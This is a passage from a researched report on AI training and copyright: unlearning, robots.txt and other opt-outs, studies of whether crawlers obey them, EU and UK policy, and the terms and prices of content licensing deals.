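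Those methods require access to the weights, but unlearned data can sometimes be recovered without it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered private information from the scores a model gives to possible next words, without further training. The newer unlearning method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning more strongly than older methods but still fell short of retraining.

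It is also hard to know when unlearning has worked. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that the usual tests overestimate success. For example, a model might pass a test on the text of a novel but still reproduce much of its content because it also learned that content from fan fiction. Deletion can also expose other people's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few people's records could reconstruct nearly everyone else's by having the few deleted, even if the model is perfectly retrained without them.

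Unlearning may still be good enough for some complaints. If a songwriter only wants a chatbot to stop printing her lyrics, making them very hard to extract solves most of her problem, especially if outsiders can't download the model. Unlearning doesn't help an author who objects to her work having been used in training at all, and a court should not accept it as proof that a model is free of her work.

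### Destroying a model

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as the data used to train them. The US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete its face recognition models, and it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built with data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the face recognition models it had developed from customers' pictures.

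These were specialised systems, and the companies agreed to the orders in settlements. No regulator or court appears to have ordered the destruction of a leading general-purpose model, though some may have the power to do so. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI. European privacy regulators can order a developer to erase a model that it trained unlawfully. But a judge would have to consider the millions of people who use the model, and one author's book may have contributed very little to the model. Destruction is probably more useful as a threat that encourages settlement than as a regular remedy.

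### The case that a ban would work anyway

Supporters of a ban can fairly object that no law needs perfect enforcement. Most people pay their taxes even though the authorities don't catch every cheat. Developers of the leading models are also unusually easy to pursue, because they are a small number of well-known companies with large revenues and thousands of employees who could become witnesses. Lawsuits have already forced Anthropic and Meta to reveal how they obtained books.

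A large enough penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught. Suppose a developer saves $50 by not seeking a writer's consent and has a 10 per cent chance of paying her $1,000, the minimum award under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Its expected penalty is $100, twice what it saves. If ten million people each won the minimum, the developer would owe $10 billion. Blumenthal, quoted by Hawley's office, argues that people need their own legal tools and shouldn't depend on "government enforcement alone". What happened to Italy's fine gives that argument some support.

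The most important argument for a ban is that it would give owners bargaining power. A developer that may train on a novel without the author's agreement has no reason to pay her for permission. If she can refuse, the developer must offer her something, up to the value the book adds to its model. On this view, a ban would rarely stop training for good, because owners and developers would make deals. The record companies' agreements with Udio fit this account, since they came after lawsuits.

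This seems right for owners with large catalogues, because developers can find them and have reason to pay them. The music deals also suggest that a serious risk of losing in court can lead developers to buy licences without a new ban. But a right to refuse does not guarantee a deal, and Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross because Ross was a competitor.

Another weakness of a ban is that it is easiest to enforce against the largest developers, whose general-purpose models depend very little on any one book. It is much harder to enforce against someone who downloads a free model and fine-tunes it on a single living novelist's work, which is what a novelist most needs protection from. Such fine-tuning need not cost much. Researchers testing these imitations made them with OpenAI's GPT-4o for a median of $81 per author. Pressure on online bookshops and model-sharing sites,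 like the Commission's questions to app stores, might help novelists more than a rule aimed at the largest developers.

### Do the alternatives have the same problems?

Most of these obstacles would remain if a legislature chose an opt-out rule, voluntary licensing or payment set by law instead of a ban.

| Obstacle | Opt-out rule | Voluntary licences | Payment set by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that a developer used a work | Same problem | Same problem for unlicensed use | Smaller if the fee depends on revenue |
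| Training abroad | Same problem | Developers have less reason to buy | Smaller if the fee applies to local sales |
| Owners nobody can find | Developers may use the works, but these owners never get to object | Developers must leave the works out or risk a lawsuit | Developers can pay, but the money may not reach the owner |
| Datasets and models already copied | Objections come too late | A licence cannot recall them | A fee can still apply to models on sale |
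| Synthetic data and distillation | Objections may have no effect | Developers can avoid the licence | A fee can still apply to the later model |
| No reliable unlearning | Later objections affect only future models | So does ending a licence | Payment does not require removal |

A developer that can secretly train without permission can just as easily ignore an objection, so the difficulty of enforcement is a poor reason to prefer an opt-out rule to an opt-in one. The cost of finding owners is a better reason, because it arises mainly under rules that require permission in advance.

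A fee on revenue avoids more of the obstacles than the other options, because the authorities could collect it without tracing each book or changing any model. But it would not let anyone refuse to have their work or data used, so it would not help the novelist's sister, who wants her illness left out of the model.

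## Can people opt out of training, and are their opt-outs obeyed?

Website owners can ask AI companies not to train on their pages, and the largest American developers have promised to respect such requests. Authors whose work appears on someone else's site have much less control, and so do people mentioned on a page. Some crawlers ignore the requests, and outsiders usually can't check whether a developer left a page out of its training set.

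### Refusing a crawler by name

The usual way to opt out is through robots.txt, a website's instructions to crawlers. Suppose the novelist moves her memoir chapter to a website of her own. She wants people to find it through search engines and chatbots, but she doesn't want developers to train on it. Her file could read:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
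Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

Each group names some crawlers and then gives a rule for them. A single slash stands for the whole site, and an asterisk stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name elsewhere. The first group allows Google's search crawler and the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use to find pages for chatbot answers. The second disallows the crawlers OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data, along with Common Crawl's. Google-Extended is a label rather than a crawler. It limits how Google's generative models may use a site's pages, while Googlebot still collects them for search.

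The last group lets a new developer's crawler take everything until the novelist hears of it and adds its name. If she changed that group's rule to "Disallow", she would also shut out small search engines and web archives. She also cannot name a crawler until its owner reveals it. OpenAI published the name GPTBot in August 2023, five months after it released GPT-4.

Many websites began to restrict AI crawlers between April 2023 and April 2024. Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 websites that had supplied popular training sets. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable terms of access, the share of text in these sets under such restrictions rose over that year from almost none to more than 5 per cent, and to more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites. News publishers acted especially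 quickly. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that 48 per cent of the most-used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

Other sites want AI crawlers to visit. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of a random sample of start-ups' websites in October 2026. Of the 569 sites with a usable result, 467 did not mention any AI crawler. Only 18 blocked a training crawler, and 15 of those allowed every AI search crawler, as the novelist's file does. Ninety-eight files named GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, but only 11 sites blocked it, so most companies that mention it let it in. The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, and their sample contains only young firms that want customers to find them. The study does show that robots.txt files normally don't mention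 AI crawlers, which counts as permission under an opt-out rule.

### One signal for several developers

A single statement that covers every developer would spare website owners from keeping a list of crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on one for almost two years. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses that an owner can allow or refuse. The label "train-ai" covers using a work to change the weights of a model that generates content, and "search" covers applications that direct people to the original page. The novelist would write "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse training and allow search.

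If two statements about the same work conflict, the refusal applies. If an owner makes no statement, the draft treats her preference as "unknown" and lets developers decide how to handle it, so the standard would work under either an opt-in or an opt-out rule. The draft's definition of search excludes summaries, so a chatbot's retrieval and summary of the novelist's chapter counts as neither search nor training, and she cannot allow or refuse it with these two labels.

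The group has struggled to agree even on this much. An earlier version failed to win consensus at its final review. The chairs then cut contested terms to get a minimal standard finished, according to the IETF's notes on the group's work. The August draft still carries a warning that it doesn't reflect a consensus. It also contains no means of enforcement, and Keller and Thomson state that it does not "ensure that preferences are followed".

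In late October 2026, before a standard was finished, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a shared training opt-out that owners add to robots.txt. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal for it. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) complains that the announcements and much of the press coverage left out the unfinished standards work and the disputes over search and competition behind the opt-out.

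The shared opt-out doesn't have exactly the same effect at every company. At Google it will also stop Gemini from basing its answers on the site's pages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. A publisher who wants to refuse training but appear in Gemini's answers will need another method. Microsoft will stop honouring two older opt-out labels on 1 March 2027, so owners who relied on them must switch or lose their protection. The companies have also set different starting dates. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, points out that publishers still depend on the companies to keep their word. One line that four of the largest developers recognise is still an improvement on a list of names.

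### Copies on other people's sites

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so it doesn't cover copies of a work on other sites. If a fan copies the novelist's chapter to a forum, the forum's operators decide whether its robots.txt file allows crawlers to take it. The same applies to extracts on a bookshop's website and to pirated copies in a shadow library, whose operators are unlikely to refuse crawlers on her behalf.

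Many creators don't even control the site where they publish. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for a 2025 study and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists had never heard of the file or couldn't edit it. Some website builders now offer a switch that adds the opt-out lines automatically. That would help the novelist on her blogging platform, but not the friend who took the photograph above the chapter, because the switch is in the novelist's account.

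Photographers can put an opt-out in the image file itself by adding a standard "data mining" field to its metadata, the hidden information that also records the date and the camera. The field stays with the image when it is copied, but websites routinely strip metadata from uploaded images to save space or protect privacy. In a slide deck, IPTC (2025), the news industry body that maintains the standard, describes the field as not yet widely implemented.

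Another remedy is a central registry. The company Spawning has run a "do not train" registry for several years, and a study for the European Commission concluded in July 2026 that an official EU-wide one would be feasible. The study recommends a pilot first (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*).

The EU registry would recognise works by a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the content of a file. The photographer would calculate the code for her picture, record it in the registry and declare her refusal. A developer that found the picture anywhere on the web would calculate the code again and look it up before training. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains that the codes can still identify a work after compression, cropping and small edits, and that owners could change their minds by updating a single record. The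 registry would solve much of the problem of stray copies and let people object without owning a website.

The registry would not decide who owns a work, according to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, so someone could register an opt-out for a picture that isn't theirs. In STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, scientific publishers object that the registry would be expensive and would not guarantee that AI companies comply. Creative Commons, which promotes open licences, nonetheless asked the Commission in October to create one, partly because developers struggle to work out which works they may use.

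None of these methods applies retroactively. If the novelist edits her robots.txt file today, the pages that Common Crawl archived last year stay in the archive, and models already trained on them don't change. Developers would like the law to keep it that way. OpenAI told the British government that if people could object at any time, each new training run would need a new legal review of old data. But developers have to prepare a training set for each new model anyway, and could use software to check the old data against a registry.

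### Do crawlers obey?

Researchers can test whether crawlers obey opt-outs by changing the instructions in a website's robots.txt file and recording which crawlers visit. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes the most careful test of this kind. Over 40 days, the researchers tried several versions of the file on their own institution's websites and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves by name. The versions ranged from asking bots to wait 30 seconds between pages to telling most of them to stay out altogether.

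| Type of bot | Obeyed the delay | Obeyed the ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, fetching pages for a user | 91% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary search engine crawlers | 78% | 19% |
| Crawlers for search marketing | 65% | 64% |

A bot that visits once an hour complies with the crawl delay even if it never reads robots.txt, so the researchers compared each bot with its behaviour before the change. They found that bots generally obeyed less as the rules became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt at all. Some bots may have broken a new rule because they were still using a saved copy of the old file. The test covers one institution and provides little evidence about bots that hide their names.

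TollBit, which helps publishers charge crawlers for access, found that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13 per cent of their requests to its customers' sites in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit profits from publishers' worries about scraping, but the rise is steep enough to take seriously.

The best evidence of a disguised crawler comes from an experiment by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. In 2025 it set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and used their robots.txt files to bar all crawlers. When Cloudflare asked the AI search company Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare traced some of the visits to software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. OpenAI's crawler, by contrast, obeyed robots.txt. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken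 another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler. The second argument has some merit, but accepting it would let almost any retrieval system ignore an opt-out.

All these tests count crawler visits, which don't show whether a page was used in training. A developer whose crawler obeys every rule may still have got the page from an archive or another copy.

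### Locks and disguises

Website owners who don't trust crawlers to obey opt-outs can block them. Cloudflare offers this as a service. Visitors to a customer's site first connect to Cloudflare's computers, which compare each crawler's stated name with its network address and behaviour. A visitor that looks like a crawler the owner has refused gets an error message instead of the page. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, so those sites have something close to an opt-in rule.

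Liu and colleagues also tested network-level blocking and found that it protects better than robots.txt, though imperfectly. A well-disguised crawler can get through, and the method shares the main weakness of robots.txt, which is that it protects only one copy of the work.

Artists can also alter the work itself. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that mislead a model about the picture's style. A model fine-tuned on charcoal portraits that an artist has treated with Glaze might learn to draw something closer to abstract painting. When Glaze's developers tested it in 2023, more than 92 per cent of the artists they surveyed judged that it had disrupted style imitation.

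Later work suggests that the protection doesn't last. Hönig and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple, widely available tools could defeat Glaze and two similar programs. One of their methods added random noise to a cloaked picture and then cleaned it up with ordinary image-enlarging software. In 2025 another team built LightShed, which could detect and remove the changes made by Nightshade, a related program meant to damage models that train on pictures it has altered. An artist can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so an imitator can wait for a better removal tool. Cloaking may still deter casual imitators, but it is weak protection against determined ones.

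### What refusal costs in search

Website owners often hesitate to block AI companies because they fear disappearing from search results. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this risk by using separately named crawlers for search and training. The risk is harder to avoid with Google, because its search crawler also supplies the AI summaries above its results, and refusing Google-Extended doesn't keep a page out of those summaries. For years, publishers who wanted to stay out of the summaries had to accept shorter extracts in ordinary results or leave Google Search.

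Regulators have begun to separate opting out of AI use from opting out of search. Britain's competition authority proposed in January 2026 that Google let publishers refuse AI summaries without losing their place in search. World IP Review's *Google must give publishers opt-out choice from AI-driven search results* has since reported that Google must offer this choice. Over the summer, the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out. Their answers may determine whether the Commission accepts the opt-out, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*.

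Appearing in search results is worth less to publishers than it was. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches that showed an AI summary and 15 per cent of those that didn't. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent of searches that showed one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since people may click less often after the kinds of search that trigger a summary. If the pattern holds, publishers have less to lose by refusing than they did a few years ago, though a small site that depends on strangers finding it still has a lot to lose.

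### Objecting to the use of personal data

People without a website can't use robots.txt to opt out. To use their right to object, they have to find the developer's form. These forms work best for people who have an account with the company, because it can match the objection to their posts.

For everyone else, the company has to find the person in its data first. In 2023 Meta offered a form for people whose information it had obtained from other sources. Artists who used it said Meta would not proceed until they supplied prompts and screenshots showing their personal information in a chatbot's answer. Under that requirement, the sister would have to get the chatbot to describe her illness before she could ask the company to leave it out. OpenAI's 2023 removal form also asked for the relevant prompts. Companies need some way to tell her from other people with the same name, but a form that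 requires this evidence can't help someone whose details are in the training set and haven't yet appeared in an answer.

Europe's data protection authorities have drafted guidelines that would require less of her. AI developers should avoid websites that block scraping with robots.txt, similar files or tests that keep out software, according to the draft described in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026). Public comments closed on 30 October 2026. If the authorities adopt the guidelines, the novelist's refusal would also protect the people she writes about, though the sister would still depend on the novelist to refuse.

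### Europe's code of practice

In the EU, a valid reservation has legal force against commercial training, so it matters which signals count as valid. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duty under the AI Act to respect reservations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

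Developers that accept the copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and will exclude websites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers. They must also take steps against output that infringes copyright and give copyright owners a way to complain. On opt-outs, they promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and any later IETF version that proves workable. The IETF's voluntary standard could therefore become a firm commitment in Europe, which helps to explain why IETF members argue so hard over definitions.

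The chapter also covers other machine-readable signals that a standards body has adopted or that interested parties generally agree on in a process run by the Commission. The European Commission adds in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that its AI Office supervises every developer's compliance with the duty to respect reservations, whether or not the developer signed the code.

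That process has gone slowly. The Commission asked for views on seven methods, and the consultation closed on 23 January 2026. They include the "do not train" registry, two systems that attach signed statements to files, and TDMRep, a format created by French publishers. The Commission plans to publish a list of agreed methods and review it at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. But CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reports strong disagreement in the responses in *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*. A workshop on 2 June didn't settle the matter, and the Commission postponed the next one.

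TDMRep shows why agreement is difficult. EDRLab, which helps develop publishing standards, reports that 143 of the 250 leading French websites use it. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objects that it isn't a formal standard and that a narrow group controls it. In *Copyright & AI*, a blog post for the technology industry, de Champris (2026) argues that none of the seven methods is fit for purpose and that the Commission should wait for the IETF, and complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops.

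Developers have good reason to want one clear format, and even Biga, who defends the opt-out rule in a brief that Meta paid for, accepts that it works only with standardised reservations. But the delay hurts owners, because while the IETF negotiates, developers can plausibly treat a French publisher's refusal as unreadable and train on the article. A company that can filter trillions of words for quality could probably read a few extra formats. Contradictory signals needn't be a serious obstacle either, if developers follow the IETF draft's rule that a refusal takes precedence.

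### Britain's abandoned opt-out

Britain considered adopting the European approach. In December 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception that would let companies train on works they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. It preferred this to the three other options it asked about, which were leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in all cases, and creating a broad exception with no opt-out.

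The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 consultation responses. Of these, 81 per cent preferred a licence in all cases, 10 per cent preferred no change, and only 3 per cent chose the government's compromise plan. Very few wanted the broad exception. Press reports often give other percentages because an earlier official count covered only answers sent through the online form. The figures don't measure public opinion, since most responses reflected the views of the creative industries and many repeated template letters that campaigners had circulated.

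Creators argued that opting out would be too burdensome for most individuals, and that developers would then use their work for free. Several AI companies expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be useless. Both could be right, because large publishers would probably opt out everything they own while most illustrators and bloggers would do nothing. Developers would then get free use mainly of work by the people least able to opt out.

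Respondents also disagreed about what an opt-out should do. Many owners wanted a single refusal to bind every developer, wherever the work appeared. AI companies wanted signals that crawlers could read when collecting the work. Nobody had a clear answer for what should happen when a song or book has several authors and only one objects.

The government also couldn't show that the exception would bring AI companies to Britain, since most developers of large models already train them abroad. It thought small firms, which find it harder to train overseas, might benefit more, but it couldn't predict how much material would remain available to them.

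On 18 March 2026 the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It proposed no replacement, so the existing law stays in force. The government promised to gather more evidence and review the tools creators can use to control their work online.

Progress since then has been slow. In August ministers pointed to the same review when they answered *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, was still asking when the review would appear. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister is now responsible for the subject.

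A leaked plan suggests that Australia's government is considering a mining exception with an opt-out, the approach Britain retreated from, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). Australia had ruled out a mining exception a year earlier.

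## How do training licences work, and what do they pay?

An opt-out lets an owner refuse training, but she needs a licence to get paid for it. A few large media companies earn tens of millions of dollars a year from licences to AI developers. Most small publishers have had no comparable offer, and some large publishers have sold writers' work without the writers' permission. Newer deals with news publishers tend to pay less for training than for articles that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question.

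### What a licence contains

Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, by Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, compares 44 deals. The deals differ in which works they cover. News Corp's 2024 licence to OpenAI includes *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London. It excludes News Corp's book publisher, HarperCollins, and Factiva, its database of other publishers' news. One likely reason is that News Corp can freely license what its own reporters write, but would need other people's agreement to license much of what is in Factiva and HarperCollins's books.

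A licence also specifies whether the developer may train on the works, use them in chatbot answers that show summaries, quotations and links, or both. *Le Monde*'s 2025 deal with Perplexity allows use in answers but not training, while *The New York Times* sold Amazon both rights, according to the deal tracker kept by Press Gazette, a British trade publication. A licence can also restrict a model's output, as in the limits that Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, negotiated on how much text Microsoft's systems may repeat word for word.

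Most deals combine a fixed fee with one that depends on use, and some pay partly in credits for the developer's own products. Deals last from two years, for the Associated Press and OpenAI, to six, for the picture agency Shutterstock and OpenAI. Many are non-exclusive, so the owner can license the same works to another developer. An early seller still risks agreeing to a low price. The Associated Press reportedly guarded against this with a clause that lets it reset its terms if another publisher gets better ones.

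A training licence is harder to end completely than a retrieval licence. The contract can forbid further training and require the developer to delete the dataset, but the developer keeps what the model has learned unless it also agrees to retire the model. Publishers seldom reveal whether they obtained such a promise. An author offered a three-year training licence therefore has reason to treat it as close to a permanent sale. Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and Politico, signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in December 2023, so it should soon become clear what a developer will pay to renew.

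### What the largest deals pay

The table lists some of the largest or most informative deals. "Disclosed" means the seller published the figure, and "reported" means it came from journalists, analysts or people who saw the offer. The HarperCollins terms come from the public dataset *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, and most of the others come from Press Gazette and Kelly.

| Seller and buyer | Sum | Status |
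|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Reported |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Reported |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Reported |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) and OpenAI, 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Reported |
| Informa and Microsoft, 2024 | More than $10 million at first, then three annual payments | Disclosed |
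| Wiley and an unnamed developer, 2024 | $23 million, once | Disclosed |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per title for three years | Reported |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Reported |
| Shutterstock and several developers | More than $100 million in total | Reported |
| Universal and Udio; Warner with Udio and Suno, 2025 | Unknown | Not disclosed |

News Corp's two deals could bring it about $100 million a year. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported the value of both deals, so the figures are probably close to the truth. The deal with OpenAI, which should run until 2029, is far larger than usual. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year.

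Companies are still signing deals, often without announcing them. Condé Nast's departing chief executive revealed its latest agreement, with Meta, at a staff meeting (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). The sum isn't public. People Inc. told investors that Meta and Apple News were significant contributors to its $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes income unrelated to AI.

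HarperCollins offered authors a set amount per book. In November 2024 the comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith posted his offer, which was $2,500 for him and $2,500 for the publisher for a three-year licence. His share came to about $833 a year before his agent's commission, and he refused it. HarperCollins said the deal covered selected non-fiction from its back catalogue and authors could choose whether to take part. The Authors Guild welcomed the choice but thought half was far too much for the publisher, since authors normally keep the right to license their work for AI training.

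The conditions of the music settlements probably matter more than the sums, which are undisclosed. Udio agreed with Universal to build a subscription service that uses licensed music and keeps users' songs inside it. Suno promised Warner that it would replace its existing models with licensed ones, a commitment that most training licences seem to lack. Warner's artists can decide whether Suno's users may make songs with their voices and likenesses.

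Film deals have had more trouble. Lionsgate let the start-up Runway train a model on its library in 2024, but TheWrap reported a year later that one studio's films were too few to train it well. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let people put its characters in videos made with OpenAI's Sora, though OpenAI could not train on Disney's films. That deal collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora.

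### Is the money moving from training to retrieval?

Kelly's spreadsheet of 91 public deals, Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), suggests that retrieval is becoming more common in AI licensing. He counts deals that give a developer live access to new material or require it to credit the source. These made up 2 of 12 deals in 2023 (17 per cent) and 11 of 28 in 2024 (39 per cent), and he projects 34 of 36 (94 per cent) for 2026. A live-access deal may also permit training, however, so this growth does not show that training is disappearing.

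By September 2026 Kelly had logged 99 AI licensing deals. He told The Media Copilot, in *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. He said roughly 40 to 50 per cent of deals now emphasise training. This comparison overstates the decline, because a deal can include training without emphasising it.

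Most entries in Press Gazette's tracker up to News Corp's deal with OpenAI in May 2024 mention training or use in the model itself. From then until the end of 2025, only two entries clearly permit it: *The New York Times*'s deal with Amazon, and a research licence that lets the video company Synthesia experiment with Shutterstock's library. The entries for *The Atlantic*, *The Washington Post*, *The Guardian* and many others describe summaries and links.

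But a publisher that doesn't mention training may still have sold training rights. The tracker's entry for *Time* describes only answers to users, yet Kelly lists *Time* among the publishers that have confirmed their work is used in training. Jon Roberts of People Inc. says in Digiday's *People Inc.'s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom* that its flat-fee deals with AI labs involve "some amount of training". Public deals may also be unrepresentative of deals as a whole. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Both sides have a reason to announce retrieval deals, which show users a publisher's name and links, but a developer that buys an archive for training has little to gain from publicity.

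The shift still looks real for news, because a developer can't get today's articles from last year's crawl. The legal position also supports it. Two American judges have held that training a chatbot can be fair use, but it is harder to defend a chatbot that closely repeats an article it has just fetched. A guest post for The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) argues that publishers' real opportunity is in how people use models, because customers pay to have problems solved, not for training data.

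Sag argues that the existing deals don't prove that developers could license their training sets. Several are mainly for reliable access to a feed of articles. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and could never have sued Google for infringement, so Google must have been paying for something other than a copyright licence. This is a strong objection to using the total value of all deals as evidence of a training market, but it doesn't apply to HarperCollins or Wiley, which sold books specifically for training.

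Novelists gain little from the move to retrieval. People ask chatbots about yesterday's election far more often than they ask them to look up a chapter of a memoir, so payment per use will favour news, reviews and reference works.

### What a million words costs

Developers buy books, articles and forum posts on very different terms, so a common unit makes the deals easier to compare. Few sellers reveal how much text they have sold, so the lengths below are assumptions, except for the number of records in the Bright Data listing.

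| Material | Price | Length | Price per million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped news articles from Bright Data | $250 | 100,000 articles × 600 words = 60 million words | $250 ÷ 60 = about $4 |
| Reddit posts and comments, one year's access | $60 million | 17 billion × 30 words = 510 billion words | $60 million ÷ 510,000 = about $118 |
| A HarperCollins book, three years | $5,000 | 100,000 words | $5,000 ÷ 0.1 = $50,000 |
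| *The New York Times*, one year | $22.5 million | 200 articles a day × 1,000 words × 365 = 73 million words | $22.5 million ÷ 73 = about $308,000 |

The Bright Data price comes from AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), an interview with Scott Purcell, who co-founded the Australian website Man of Many. He calculates that at a quarter of a cent per article, the site's archive of 10,000 articles is worth $25, although it cost millions to produce. Purcell regards this as the minimum from which every negotiation starts. That seems right for old articles on the open web. But Bright Data's $250 pays for scraping the text and doesn't include the publishers' permission, so it isn't a licence price. The roughly $3,100 per book in Anthropic's piracy settlement isn't one either.

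Even if the assumed lengths are wrong by a factor of three, that error is far too small to explain the differences in price. Amazon's payment looks highest partly because it also covers the right to display new articles, and because the calculation includes only one year's output, not the archive. Reddit's price per word is low because Reddit has an enormous amount of text.

These prices also show why nobody licenses a whole training set book by book. DeepSeek-V4's training set is about as long as 240 million novels, which would cost $1.2 trillion to license at HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 per book. But a developer could afford a selection. At the same rate, 100,000 books would cost $500 million, a third of what Anthropic is paying to settle with authors.

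### Licensing through a collective

A collective licensing organisation can spare both sides most of the negotiation by selling one licence for many owners' works. The schemes here are voluntary, so they cover only owners who have agreed to join. (Some countries extend such licences to non-members by law.)

Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, which has long sold photocopying licences to schools and businesses, announced in 2025 that it would offer one for training and fine-tuning AI. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* predicts modest payments, based on what collective licensing bodies pay out now. An attraction for writers is that their own society, ALCS, pays them directly. Under its general rules (ALCS, 2024), a sole author receives a work's full allocation. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center's *Addressing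 Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* describes a similar licence for organisations whose models will serve external users.

STIM, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 Swedish songwriters, composers and music publishers, introduced a licence for AI music companies in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a small Stockholm start-up. Licensees must use software that estimates which songs influenced each new track, so that STIM can divide the royalties. Fair payment therefore depends on the accuracy of those estimates, but it is difficult to trace a song's influence through a model's billions of weights.

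Web publishers can use Really Simple Licensing (RSL) to add payment terms to robots.txt. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* explains that a website can use RSL to ask for a fee each time a company copies a page. A text file can't collect the money, so RSL's founders also created a non-profit to negotiate for publishers. One of its representatives told WAN-IFRA (2026), the world association of news publishers, that AI companies could "just do one deal with the collective" instead of 100,000.

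In November 2026 that organisation launched under a new name, the Internet Licensing Collective, with more than 3,000 media brands, owners and platforms. The collective's first licensee is Scout, Yahoo's AI search engine, according to Schwartz (2026) in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*. Yahoo will pay for articles that Scout uses in its answers. None of the leading chatbot developers has signed yet.

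Yahoo pays one fee for everything in the collective. Co-founder Doug Leeds says in Guaglione (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, that the fee depends on revenue and that the percentage rises as the business grows, which keeps the cost low for newcomers. He wouldn't disclose Yahoo's rate. The collective divides the money according to how Scout uses each publisher's work and whether it credits the publisher. An article used to check a fact may earn less than detailed election results displayed with a credit to the Associated Press, according to a passage quoted in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*.

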